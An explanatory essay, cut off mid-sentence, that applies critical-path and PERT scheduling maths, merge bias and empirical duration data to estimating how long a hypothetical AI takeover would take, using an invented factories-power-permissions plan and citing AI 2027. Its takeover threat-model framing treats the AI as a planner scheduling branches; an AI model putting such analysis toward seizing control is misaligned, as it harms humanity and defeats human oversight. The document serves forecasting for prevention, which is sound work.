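# How uncertain step durations and parallel branches affect estimates of how long an AI takeover would take

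## What is being timed, and how do planners calculate a duration?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical process in which AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources against the will of humans. People who study this possibility often describe it as a dated scenario. For example, an AI system wins a government's trust one month, its factories are multiplying a year later, and some time after that humans no longer make any important decisions. Such a scenario has the form of a project plan, and engineers have had formal methods for estimating the length of a project since the late 1950s. These methods apply here because, as in building a missile or a chemical plant, many tasks overlap and nobody knows beforehand how long any of them will take.

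### Where the clock starts and stops

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an oversight committee votes in October 2027 to keep using an AI system that its developer's safety researchers suspect of working against them. By the end of December, humans have probably lost their last plausible chance of controlling their future, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost all of them.

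This takeover lasts about two months if measured from the vote to the loss of control, and more than two and a half years if measured from the vote to the killing. Both answers are correct, because a takeover duration is the time from a stated starting event to a stated end event. Readers can compare two durations only if they know both events for each.

The earlier of the two end events is the point of no return, the moment after which humans can no longer stop the takeover. It may come long before the takeover is complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued this in a 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined by its makers, but nobody knows how to align it (give it goals that its makers would endorse), and rival developers will soon release their own. Conquering the world might then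 take years, but Kokotajlo counts the outcome as settled once too little time remains to convince the rivals of the danger.

The point of no return is the date that matters to anyone who hopes to prevent a takeover. It is harder to pinpoint than the date of a coup. Kokotajlo concedes that humans may lose influence over several years rather than on a single day. The date also depends on who might intervene and what they can do. For example, a government that can cut the power to datacentres reaches its point of no return later than a regulator that can only issue fines.

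The choice of end event can change an estimate by a decade. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a post by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. Both ranges start from the day of the post, so they include the wait before any takeover begins, and the gap between the two events could be anywhere from 5 to 19 years. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a usable definition of the earlier event, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This definition is broader than takeover because it also covers cases where people passively hand over control.

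Estimates also start from different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast they transform the economy, and warns that outsiders might see little of fast progress inside a laboratory. A duration measured from a laboratory breakthrough could therefore be much longer than one measured from the first visible change in the economy.

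Military planners faced a milder form of this problem. The US Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) criticizes the office's own progress charts for defining milestones with words such as "evaluate" and "test", which left wide latitude about when they had been achieved. The milestone "humans lose control" leaves even more.

### Steps, branches and the critical path

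Once the start and end points are fixed, a planner divides the work between them into steps, each with an uncertain duration, and works out which steps must come before others. For example, builders cannot pour concrete until they have put up the forms that hold it. Dependent steps make a chain, and a chain that runs at the same time as other chains is a branch. Branches meet at a merge point, where the next step cannot start until every incoming branch has finished. A factory, for instance, needs both machines and electricity before it can produce anything.

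Planners add the durations of steps in a chain. Where parallel branches merge, the next step can't start until the last branch finishes, so finishing the other branches early doesn't shorten the total.

Kelley and Walker turned this into a procedure for computers, the critical path method. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, date its beginnings to December 1956, when the chemical company DuPont, Walker's employer, was looking for better ways to run its operations. DuPont worked with Remington Rand Univac, the computer maker that employed Kelley. In the published version, Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, draw each job as an arrow between two numbered events. If t(i) is the earliest time at which event i can happen, and y(i, j) is the duration of the job that leads from event i to event j, then

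t(0) = 0, and t(j) = the largest value of t(i) + y(i, j) over all jobs that lead into event j.

Planners first work forward through the plan to find the earliest time each event can happen, including the finish. They then work backward from the finish to find the latest time each event can happen without delaying the end. The difference between the two times is slack. Steps without slack form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the length of the plan. A month's delay on the critical path delays the whole project by a month, but a delay elsewhere has no effect on the finish until the slack runs out.

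All of this is straightforward when every job has one fixed duration, as users of the method normally assume. Kelley and Walker also wrote down the equations for random durations, but they did not manage to define how critical a single job is in that case. They described the difficulties as partly philosophical and partly mathematical. Part of the difficulty is that the longest chain of jobs can be a different one each time when durations are random.

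### Three guesses for each step

The Navy's Special Projects Office could not treat durations as fixed. It was developing Polaris, a nuclear missile for submarines, and had to track perhaps 5,000 events, many of them in research that nobody had done before. On 27 January 1958 a team from the office, the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton and Lockheed's missile division began work on PERT, which first stood for Program Evaluation Research Task and soon afterwards for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. In 1959 Malcolm, Roseboom, Clark and Fazar described the method to a wider readership in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*.

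Engineers on the missile programme had said that the only realistic way to estimate a research task was to give a range. The team therefore asked the people responsible for each step for three guesses:

- a, the optimistic time, which the work has practically no hope of beating;
- m, the most likely time;
- b, the pessimistic time, which the work will not exceed, "barring acts of God".

The estimate b excludes acts of God, which in the report's sense include wrecks, unusual strikes and the failure of a research project that every expert expected to succeed. If the experts disagree about a project, b must allow time for it to fail and start again. Anyone who applied this rule to a takeover plan would have to decide whether discovery by humans is a foreseeable difficulty, which b covers, or an act of God, which it excludes.

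From the three guesses PERT calculates two numbers for each step:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

standard deviation = (b − a)/6

The mean is the average duration, weighted by probability. Its formula gives the most likely time four times the weight of either extreme, which approximates the average of a smooth, single-peaked curve drawn between a and b. The standard deviation measures the spread around the mean. Its formula divides the distance from a to b by six, which assumes that the extremes are six standard deviations apart. That range holds nearly all of a bell curve, so both extremes are treated as rare.

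Clark (1962), in *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*, acknowledged that the published details of these choices had confused many analysts and set out to explain where the curve came from. Two years later, *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* listed the shape of the curve, the two formulas and the imprecision of the guesses as separate sources of error.

Once every step has a mean duration, PERT finds the critical path the same way Kelley and Walker did. In a worked example from the Navy Special Projects Office, two chains of steps lead to the final event, one with a mean completion date of week 92 and the other of week 84. PERT uses the later date and ignores the shorter chain. It then adds up the variances (the squared standard deviations) along the longer chain. They total 38, so the standard deviation is about 6 weeks. A normal curve with that mean and standard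 deviation gives a 5 percent chance of meeting a scheduled date in week 82.

### Most likely, median and mean

Planners reduce an uncertain duration to a point estimate, a single number or date, in more than one way, and the choice can change the estimate. If a step takes 8 months with probability 1/4, 10 months with probability 1/2 and 18 months with probability 1/4, its most likely duration is 10 months. The median is also 10 months, because equal shares of the probability lie below and above it. The mean is 8/4 + 10/2 + 18/4 = 11.5 months.

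The mean is higher because the step can finish at most 2 months before its most likely time but up to 8 months after it. A duration that can overrun by much more than it can finish early is right-skewed, and *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) treats this as usual for project tasks. This makes sense because there is a limit to how fast a crew can put up a building but no comparable limit on how late a part can arrive.

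The most likely value can also differ from the median. Kokotajlo's median year for an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI-driven AI progress, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The team kept the story centred on 2027, partly because that was still his most likely year.

The mean is the only one of the three measures that can safely be added along a chain of steps. Ten independent steps like the one above, done one after another, have a mean total of 115 months. Adding their most likely values gives 100 months, and the chain takes longer than that about 88 percent of the time, even though 10 months is a reasonable guess for each step.

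### The example plan

The calculations from here on use a small invented plan, whose numbers are not estimates of anything real. The plan starts when a planner begins work on three branches at once: building factories, securing a power supply for them, and obtaining the permissions to run them. Each branch takes 8 months with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/2 and 18 with probability 1/4. When all three have finished, a final joint step takes 2, 3 or 7 months, with the same respective probabilities. The plan ends when this step has brought the site into operation.

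All four are physical steps, meaning their durations depend on matter, machines or other people, not on the planner's thinking. Their durations are independent, so the plan has no shared delay, such as a steel shortage that slows several steps at once.

| Months | Short (1/4) | Most likely (1/2) | Long (1/4) | PERT mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 8 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 11.5 |
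| Power supply | 8 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Permissions | 8 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Final joint step | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| One branch plus the joint step | | 13 | | 14.5 | 15.25 |

The bottom row shows three point estimates for the same plan. Adding the most likely values gives 10 + 3 = 13 months, the PERT formula gives 11 + 3.5 = 14.5 months, and the true means give 11.5 + 3.75 = 15.25 months. The PERT estimate is below the true mean because the formula gives each extreme a weight of 1/6, while each extreme has a probability of 1/4 in the example plan.

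PERT misestimates the spread more than the mean. It gives one branch a standard deviation of 10/6, or about 1.7 months, when the true value is about 3.8. For a single branch followed by the joint step, PERT puts the probability of finishing by month 18 at 97 percent, when the true probability is 75 percent. PERT's accuracy depends heavily on whether an estimator's "pessimistic" time is a rare event or happens one time in four. The example plan makes its extremes common by construction, so it doesn't prove that PERT fails on real projects.

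None of the three figures is the plan's expected duration, not even the 15.25 months calculated from the true means. Each adds the duration of the joint step to that of a single branch, which assumes that the other two branches never finish later. But the joint step can't start until all three branches finish, and on average the last of the three finishes later than any one branch considered alone. Schedulers call this difference merge bias. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, credits the mathematician Ray Fulkerson with noticing in the early 1960s that PERT makes this error systematically, and that the error always makes its estimates too short.

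## Why does a plan take longer when several branches must all finish?

When several branches have uncertain durations, at least one is likely to run slow, and early finishes on the others can't make up for it. The resulting delay, called merge bias, can be zero or can add several months to a plan of just over a year.

### The chance that every branch is on time

*Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), describes a project that ends with an electrical test and a plumbing test, each with a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. If the tests are independent, meaning a delay in one doesn't change the odds of a delay in the other, the chance that both finish on time is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. In the other 64 percent of cases, at least one test overruns and delays the project. The project will therefore probably be late,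 even though each test will probably be on time. A third independent test with the same odds lowers the project's chance of finishing on time to 22 percent.

A planner who wants a better chance of finishing the same work on time has to promise a later date. For a 60 percent chance that all three tests finish on time, each test needs about an 84 percent chance, because 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.6.

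Real schedules can have far more than three branches at a merge point. GAO examined the schedule for the third National Security Cutter, a ship Northrop Grumman was building for the US Coast Guard. In February 2011, 3,920 activities remained. The company's officials were most worried about the milestone for the ship's preliminary delivery, which was already five days behind and had 57 predecessors converging on it. Nobody had done a risk analysis of the schedule because the production contract didn't require one, and a management review two months earlier had listed only one risk.

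A milestone can be likely to slip even when each of its predecessors is likely to be on time. If each of those 57 predecessors had a 99 percent chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would be on time would be 56 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be 5 percent. These figures are illustrations, not GAO's estimates. The true odds were probably better, since some predecessors may have had time to spare and delays in one shipyard tend to occur together.

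### Why adding up averages gives too short an answer

The same effect appears in expected durations. In *Project schedule risk analysis*, Hulett (2000) took a chain of five tasks that lasts 17 days if you add up the scheduled durations and 21 days if you add up the means. He then simulated a project 5,000 times with random durations, in which three identical copies of the chain ran in parallel and all had to finish. The average project took 24 days. Each chain had about a 45 percent chance of finishing by day 21, but the project had only about a 10 percent chance, close to 0.45³, or 9 percent. The 17-day schedule was therefore seven days too short, four because the task durations were right-skewed and three because the project had to wait for all three chains.

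The extra three days are easier to understand with dice, which *M-PERT* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) uses for this purpose. If two branches each last as many months as the roll of a six-sided die, each takes 3.5 months on average. The next step must wait for the longer branch, which takes about 4.5 months on average.

For n branches with durations X₁ to Xₙ, the general rule is

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

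where E stands for the mean. The left side is the expected time to the merge point. The right side is the longest of the branches' mean durations, which is what a planner gets by working with averages from the start. Merge bias is the difference between them.

The time to the merge point is always at least as long as the first branch takes, so the mean time to the merge point is at least as long as the first branch's mean. The same holds for every other branch, including the one with the longest mean. This is true whatever the shape of the distributions, and the branches don't have to be independent. It is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that if a function's graph curves upward, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The maximum is such a function, which is why Trietsch and Baker call PERT's version of the error the Jensen gap.

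The same rule applies to a whole plan. The plan's duration is the length of the longest route from start to finish, and the mean length of any single route is the sum of its steps' mean durations. So a planner who replaces every uncertain duration with its mean and then finds the longest route, or critical path, never overestimates the plan's expected duration. According to Lindsey (1970), in *Another Estimate of Expected Critical Path Length in PERT Networks*, this estimate is correct if and only if no other route can ever take longer than the one chosen using the means. For example, if a factory takes between 12 and 18 months and its power supply between 6 and 10, the factory always finishes last and the merge adds no time. The merge also adds no time if all the branches always take equally long, as they would if a single shared delay controlled them all.

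PERT's inventors conceded in their 1959 article, which Ballesteros-Pérez quotes, that their simplification made the expected times of events "always too small".

### The example plan, worked out in full

In the example plan, factories, power supply and permissions each take 8, 10 or 18 months with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. There are 27 combinations of durations, but the branches can merge only in month 8, 10 or 18.

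- Month 8 requires all three branches to be short, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.
- Month 10 requires that no branch takes 18 months and at least one takes 10. The first condition alone has a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 27/64. Subtracting the case where all three are short leaves 26/64.
- Month 18 takes the remaining 37/64.

The expected time to the merge point is (8 × 1 + 10 × 26 + 18 × 37)/64 = 14.6 months. Each branch alone has a mean of 11.5 months, so the merge bias is 3.1 months. The most likely duration also rises, from 10 months for a single branch to 18 months for all three to finish.

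The same calculation works for any number of identical branches.

| Branches that must all finish | Chance that all finish within 10 months | Expected months to the merge point | Merge bias in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 11.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 42% | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 24% | 16.1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6% | 17.5 | 6.0 |

The final joint step takes 3.75 months on average, so the expected duration of the whole plan is 14.6 + 3.75 = 18.3 months, compared with 15.25 months from adding means. The plan has about a 32 percent chance of finishing within 15.25 months, and its most likely duration is 21 months.

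Requiring every branch to finish also lowers the chance of meeting a deadline. The chance of finishing by month 18 is 75 percent for one branch and the joint step, but 42 percent for the full plan.

### Shortcuts by Fulkerson and Clark

Listing every combination of durations is practical for three branches but not for a plan with thousands of steps. Fulkerson's 1962 paper, *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, gives an estimate that requires less computation. It is never worse than the estimate from using mean durations, and is usually much better. The planner works forward through the plan. At each event, they list the possible durations of the jobs that lead directly into it, find the latest arrival in each combination, and average the results. Each earlier event is represented by a single estimated figure.

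For the example plan this gives the correct 14.6 months, because each branch is a single job that leads directly into the merge point. But Lindsey shows that the method can miss the bias entirely. In his example, two jobs each take 0 or 1 units of time with equal odds, and each is followed by a job of fixed length before the merge. Excluding the fixed jobs, the true expected time is 3/4. Fulkerson's method gives 1/2, the same as the plain averages, because it accounts only for uncertainty in the jobs that lead directly into the merge. Lindsey's own method uses more of the earlier uncertainty, and its estimate lies between Fulkerson's and the true value. *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* (1967) develops two more estimates, which also approach the true duration from below.

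Clark, a member of the original PERT team, published a different shortcut in 1961. It gives the expected maximum of two durations that follow normal curves. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, prints it for independent branches with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

expected time to merge = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α)

Here a = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a. φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α, and Φ(α) is the area under the curve to the left of α, which is also the probability that the first branch finishes after the second. The formula weights each mean by the chance that its branch finishes last, then adds a term that grows with the combined spread.

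Two branches of the example plan each have a mean of 11.5 months and a standard deviation of 3.84, so a = 5.43, α = 0 and φ(α) = 0.399. The expected time to merge is 11.5 + 5.43 × 0.399 = 13.7 months. Clark's formula is close to the exact answer of 13.4, even though durations of 8, 10 or 18 months are far from normally distributed. For three branches, a planner can treat the result for two as a new normal duration and apply the formula again. Baker and Trietsch (2019) say in *Research Notes for Chapter 16* that Clark's paper should have become a classic, but it attracted very little attention for a long time.

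### What makes the delay large or small

According to GAO, merge bias depends on the number of merging paths, the risk on each path, and the free float (a form of slack) before the milestone.

Adding a branch never shortens a plan, but each extra branch adds less delay than the one before. Van Slyke simulated parallel paths, each with a mean duration of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The average time for all the paths to finish was 10.55 with two paths, 10.86 with three, 11.24 with five and 11.65 with ten. The delay also has a limit in the example plan, where the branches can't merge later than month 18 because no branch ever takes longer than that.

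The number of branches that must finish depends on the end event being estimated. If a takeover plan's point of no return requires only two of the branches that the complete takeover requires, the estimated date of the point of no return has less merge bias. An estimate for one event therefore can't simply be shifted to get an estimate for the other.

The spread of the branches' durations matters even more than the number of branches. Van Slyke's ten paths overran their common mean by about 16 percent, while ten branches of the example plan overrun theirs by more than half. The standard deviation is a tenth of the mean for his paths and a third of the mean for the example plan's branches. If the mean stays the same and every deviation from it shrinks by the same factor, merge bias shrinks by that factor too. For example, if each branch of the example plan took 9.75, 10.75 or 14.75 months,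 its mean would still be 11.5 but every deviation would be half as large, and merge bias for three branches would fall from 3.1 months to about 1.5.

Van Slyke also simulated a small network from a US Air Force handbook, using the same three guesses for each step but different probability curves. With PERT's usual curve, PERT's estimate was 66 and the simulated mean was 67.0. With triangular curves, the figures were 69 and 71.7. When every duration between the two extremes was equally likely, they were 72 and 77.6. The plan's layout was the same in all three runs, so the gap widened from 1 to 5.6 only because the later curves put more weight near the extremes.

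A branch with slack adds less delay. But Nicholson's *A Critical Look at PERT Analysis* (1971) shows that PERT calculates slack from mean durations, so a branch with four months of slack has four months on average and may have none in a bad case. If the permissions branch of the example plan were always 4 months shorter, at 4, 6 or 14 months, the expected time to the merge point would fall only from 14.6 to 14.0 months. Without the permissions branch it would be 13.4 months, so the branch still adds more than half a month despite its average slack of 4 months. It would add nothing only if it could never finish last, which would be the case if it were 10 months shorter.

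In Van Slyke's simulations, when the spread is small, the effect fades quickly as the second path gets shorter. With one path at a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, adding a second path with a mean of 9.5 raised the expected duration to 10.35. A second path with a mean of 8 raised it to 10.04, and one with a mean of 5 made no visible difference. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the slack compares with the spread. Two months of slack is ample if durations vary by a few weeks, but not if they vary by a year. The effects of many shorter paths can also add up, and Van Slyke warned that the error may be significant even if each alternative path has only a small chance of becoming the longest.

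A fourth influence, missing from GAO's list, is how often the branches have to wait for one another. Suppose the factories, the power supply and the permissions each go through four stages, and every stage takes 8, 10 or 18 months as before. Adding the mean stage durations gives 46 months for each branch. If the three branches run separately and meet only at the end, the expected duration is 52.6 months. If they have to wait for one another after every stage, it is 58.4 months, because each stage starts only when the slowest branch is ready, so a branch can't use time saved in one stage to offset a delay in another.

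This calculation also gives the best reason to expect modest merge bias in long plans. When the branches meet only at the end, the bias is 14 percent of the 46 months, compared with 27 percent for a single stage. In a long chain of independent steps, those that finish early partly offset those that run late, so the spread of the total duration grows more slowly than the chain's length. Delays that affect several steps at once weaken this effect.

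Branches may also share steps, and then they tend to run long or short together. Van Slyke simulated pairs of five-step chains, each with a mean of 50. When the two chains shared no steps, finishing both took 51.24 on average. The excess shrank as the chains shared more steps, down to 50.80 for the pair with the most overlap.

This assumes that every branch must finish. If any one of several branches is enough, the next step waits only for the fastest, and extra branches shorten the plan.

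### Which branch finishes last

PERT gives a single critical path, but the longest path can vary when durations are random. Van Slyke considered this one of the method's more misleading features and proposed giving each step a criticality index, the probability that it lies on the longest path. For a branch leading into a merge point, the index is the share of cases in which that branch finishes last. Baker and Trietsch report that Van Slyke credited the term "criticality" to MacCrimmon and Ryavec of the RAND Corporation.

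The branch with the longest mean duration can have a low index. Suppose a plan has only two branches. Factories take 8, 10 or 18 months as before, with a mean of 11.5, and permissions always take 11 months. A planner who compares means will put factories on the critical path. But factories finish last only when they take 18 months, so their index is 25 percent and the index for permissions is 75 percent. A planner who compares most likely durations, 10 months against 11, will pick permissions instead.

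In this plan, the expected time to the merge point is 12.75 months. Taking one month off permissions reduces it by 0.75 months, and taking one month off every possible duration for factories reduces it by 0.25 months, matching the two branches' indices. But the index measures how often a branch causes delay, not how much delay it causes. If the planner could rule out the 18-month outcome for factories, so that they took 10 months instead, the merge would always come in month 11 and the plan would save 1.75 months. Preventing that rare long overrun in the less critical branch is therefore a better target than speeding up permissions, since even instant permissions would save only 1.25 months.

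Van Slyke found a sharper case in a simulation with 10,000 runs. The two jobs on PERT's critical path were on the longest path in 27 percent of runs, while a job off the critical path was on the longest path in 72 percent. That job led into several parallel continuations. None of them was the longest on average, but one or another usually came out longest. A manager who relied on PERT's critical path would therefore have been watching the wrong job in nearly three quarters of runs. Hartley and Wortham's 1966 paper, *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis*, lists misidentified critical paths and optimistic completion times as known results of PERT's approximations.

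### How wrong PERT was in tests

According to Ballesteros-Pérez, the US Air Force commissioned MacCrimmon and Ryavec's analysis because PERT's forecasts for its projects showed consistent errors. Their paper, *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), separated the errors in single steps from the errors in the network. By Ballesteros-Pérez's summary, it found that PERT underestimates a network's mean duration and overestimates its variance unless one path is clearly longer than the next longest. Van Slyke's simulation of the Air Force handbook network fits this. The simulated project finished later on average than PERT predicted, but its variance was 42.4 against PERT's 60.3, so its finish was somewhat more predictable.

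Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, cite MacCrimmon and Ryavec for errors from PERT's assumptions of up to 33 percent in the mean and 17 percent in the standard deviation in extreme cases, and of less than 5 or 10 percent in more realistic ones. These figures cover PERT's assumptions in general, including the curve it fits to each step, so they don't isolate merge bias. Sullivan and Hayya also cite an example by Hartley and Wortham in which PERT's expected duration was too low by 172 percent. That percentage must be relative to PERT's own estimate, since an estimate can't fall short by more than 100 percent of the true value, so the true duration would be about 2.7 times the estimate.

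Ellwein (1966), in *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions Used*, assumed that the distribution of every step's duration was known exactly, which removed the errors in single steps. His network had one path of three steps and two paths of two steps, and every step had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. PERT gave an expected duration of 3.00 and Clark's formulas gave 3.48, so PERT was 14 percent too low even though its critical path was 50 percent longer than either of the other paths. PERT's standard deviation was 18 percent too high. The spread in this test is extreme, since a normal curve with these values gives about one step in six a negative duration. Ellwein warned that the size of the error is a poor guide to other networks, though its direction is general.

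These networks were invented or came from textbooks, but Klingel's *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) reported on an actual project from his work at the Standard Oil Company in Ohio. PERT's bias was very large, making the manager's chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor. Klingel traced the bias to several parallel paths with roughly equal mean durations and large variances, and recommended simulation for such plans. Fifteen years later, Schonberger's *Why Projects Are “Always” Late* (1981) found that managers generally still weren't using the results of network simulation in their decisions.

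The moderate errors that MacCrimmon and Ryavec thought realistic apply to projects where one path is much longer than the others or durations vary little. A takeover plan would meet both of Klingel's conditions for a large bias if factories, power and permissions each took about as long and nobody could estimate that time to within a year.

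## How do real projects run against their estimates?

Merge bias grows with the spread of the branches' durations, and durations in records of finished projects usually vary more than those in the example plan.

### How widely single steps vary

Trietsch and Baker use records from several groups of projects, including software development and house building. For each step, they divide the actual duration by the estimate, so a step that took twice as long as planned has a ratio of 2. They measure the spread of these ratios by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The smallest value in any data set was about 0.37, the median was about 1 and the largest was above 2. The coefficient for a branch of the example plan is 0.33, which is lower than in any of the real data sets.

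In every test, the ratios were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve. A lognormal duration has no upper limit, and it is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half its median. If c is the coefficient of variation, the mean is √(1 + c²) times the median, and the most likely duration is the median divided by 1 + c². The table applies this to a step with a median of 10 months.

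| Coefficient of variation | Most likely (months) | Median | Mean | Time with a 10% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 8.8 | 10 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10 | 14.1 | 29.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 22.4 | 50.8 |

At the typical spread of 1, the mean is almost three times the most likely duration. In the example plan, using the mean instead of the most likely duration changes a branch by only a month and a half.

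Some of the data fit a lognormal curve only after a correction, because crews often report an early finish as "on time". *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies* (Colin and Vanhoucke, 2015) describes a commercial building project in which 35 of 71 steps supposedly took exactly as long as planned. The project took 360 working days instead of the planned 291. Hidden early finishes matter because the next crew can't start early if nobody tells them the previous step is done.

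Later tests of the lognormal curve were less clear-cut. Colin and Vanhoucke could confirm it for thirteen of the 51 projects in a database, and eleven of those thirteen were in construction. *A Statistical Method for Estimating Activity Uncertainty Parameters to Improve Project Forecasting* (2019) reports that, in a larger version of the database, 97 percent of groups passed the test once managers had grouped similar steps. But small groups pass such tests easily, so this result is weak evidence for the curve.

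*Duration and cost variability of construction activities* (Ballesteros-Pérez, Sanz-Ablanedo and colleagues, 2020) covers 101 projects with more than 5,000 steps. On a logarithmic scale, the ratios of actual to estimated duration were roughly symmetrical, as the lognormal curve requires, but extreme values were more common than it predicts. The spread was narrower than in Trietsch and Baker's data, and for civil engineering it corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. A spread of 1 may therefore be too wide for ordinary construction, but 0.33 is at the low end of both sets of data.

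### Why PERT misses its dates

PERT's curve, a beta distribution, can't represent spreads as wide as most of those in Trietsch and Baker's data. For a step with optimistic, most likely and pessimistic times a, m and b, PERT's formulas give

coefficient of variation = (b − a)/(a + 4m + b)

Under the beta calculation, the ratio of a step's standard deviation to its mean can never exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the optimistic and most likely times are both zero. Trietsch and Baker find that the calculation gives a good approximation only up to a ratio of 0.66, and 80 percent of their cases exceed that. Even to reach 0.66, an estimator who gave an optimistic time of zero would have to make the pessimistic time almost eight times the most likely one. People rarely guess that widely. Trietsch and Baker cite work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that when people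 gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, only about 70 percent of outcomes fell inside them.

Trietsch and Baker also tested PERT's approach on nine finished projects that one manager had run for the same organisation. Eight of the nine would have missed the dates by which PERT gave them a 90 percent chance of finishing. The test favoured PERT by replacing its beta distribution with a lognormal one. Merge bias can't explain the misses, because the test added up all the steps as if they formed a single chain. The main cause was consistent optimism in the estimates, and the assumption that steps vary independently added to the error. When Trietsch and Baker forecast each project from the record of the other eight, eight of the nine met their 90 percent dates.

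Optimism was a smaller problem in a second family of five projects. By PERT's calculation, two of the five finished within the earliest 1 percent of possible outcomes and one within the latest 1 percent. If the method were sound, about one project in fifty would land in one of these two extremes. The likely reason is that steps in the same project tended to run fast or slow together. Baker and Trietsch (2010) warn in *Research Notes for Appendix A* that the data for this family were crude, with estimates in whole months and nearly all results in whole weeks, and they ask other researchers to check the method.

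### Delays that several steps share

If a chain has nine equal, independent steps, each with a coefficient of variation of 1, its total duration has a coefficient of 0.33, because steps that finish early partly offset steps that finish late. Each branch of the example plan has the same coefficient, so the plan could be realistic if each branch consisted of about nine steps that varied independently, but Trietsch and Baker's evidence suggests that real steps don't vary independently.

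They model the problem with a simple product:

duration of a step = common factor × own factor

The common factor is the same for every step in a project. If it is 1.3, everything takes 30 percent longer than it otherwise would. Each step also has its own factor, which is independent of the others. For a chain of n equal steps, the coefficient of variation c of the total follows from

1 + c² = (1 + c_common²)(1 + c_own²/n)

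The table uses c_own = 1, the typical value in the field data, and compares a project with no common factor to one whose common factor has a coefficient of 0.5 (an illustrative value).

| Steps in the chain | Relative spread, no common factor | Relative spread, common factor of spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

As the number of steps grows, the factors specific to each step average out. The factor common to all steps doesn't, because it multiplies the total, so the relative spread never falls below 0.5. A planner who ignores the common factor will think a hundred-step plan is very predictable, when it could easily take 50% longer than expected.

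At a merge point, a factor shared by all the branches lengthens them in proportion, so it can't change which one finishes last. Merge bias then comes only from the differences between branches. In the example plan, merge bias is zero if the three branches always move together, so that all take 8 months, all take 10 or all take 18. If they move together half the time and vary independently the other half, merge bias is between zero and its value for fully independent branches.

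| How the three branches vary | Expected months to the merge point | Chance of merging in month 8 | Chance of merging in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14.6 | 2% | 58% |
| Together half the time | 13.0 | 13% | 41% |
| Always together | 11.5 | 25% | 25% |

Suppose the final joint step also runs fast or slow together with the branches. The whole plan then takes 10, 13 or 25 months, with a mean of 15.25, compared with 18.3 when all the steps are independent. The chance of the worst case, 25 months, rises from 14 to 25 percent, and the chance of the best case, 10 months, rises from about 0.4 to 25 percent. Shared delays therefore shorten the plan on average but make its length harder to predict. For anyone trying to stop a takeover, the higher chance of a 10-month plan may matter most, because it leaves the least time to respond.

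A single cause could slow many steps of a takeover plan at once. If one company makes the transformers for both the factories and their power supply, a fire at its plant would delay both branches. A war could close ports, divert steel and leave officials with no time for permits. A human crackdown would probably hit every branch in the same week, and might end the plan instead of delaying it. Shared causes can also speed a plan up, as when a friendly government removes obstacles to all three branches.

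The planner's mistakes belong on this list. If a single AI system estimates every step and misunderstands how construction firms work, its estimates will be wrong in the same direction throughout the plan. Trietsch and Baker can estimate the size of the common factor because organisations have records of earlier projects. Nobody has such records for takeovers, so the half-and-half case above is only an illustration.

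### Branches that need the same resource

Parallel branches can also delay one another by competing for a scarce resource. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) points out that PERT misses this because it assumes independence. The usual remedy, which Trietsch and Baker adopt, is to schedule the competing steps in a set order, as if one needed the other's result.

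If the factories and the power supply in the example plan need the same specialist crew throughout, one has to wait until the other is complete. Together they take 23 months on average, so the expected time to the merge point rises from 14.6 months to 23.0. Permissions almost never finish last, so hardly any merge bias remains. A scenario with many activities under way at once therefore assumes that the planner has enough crews, machines and materials for all of them.

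### Steps that fail and start again

So far, every step has succeeded eventually at the first attempt. Some steps fail outright and have to start again. If each attempt takes time d and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts, the average number of attempts is 1/p, so

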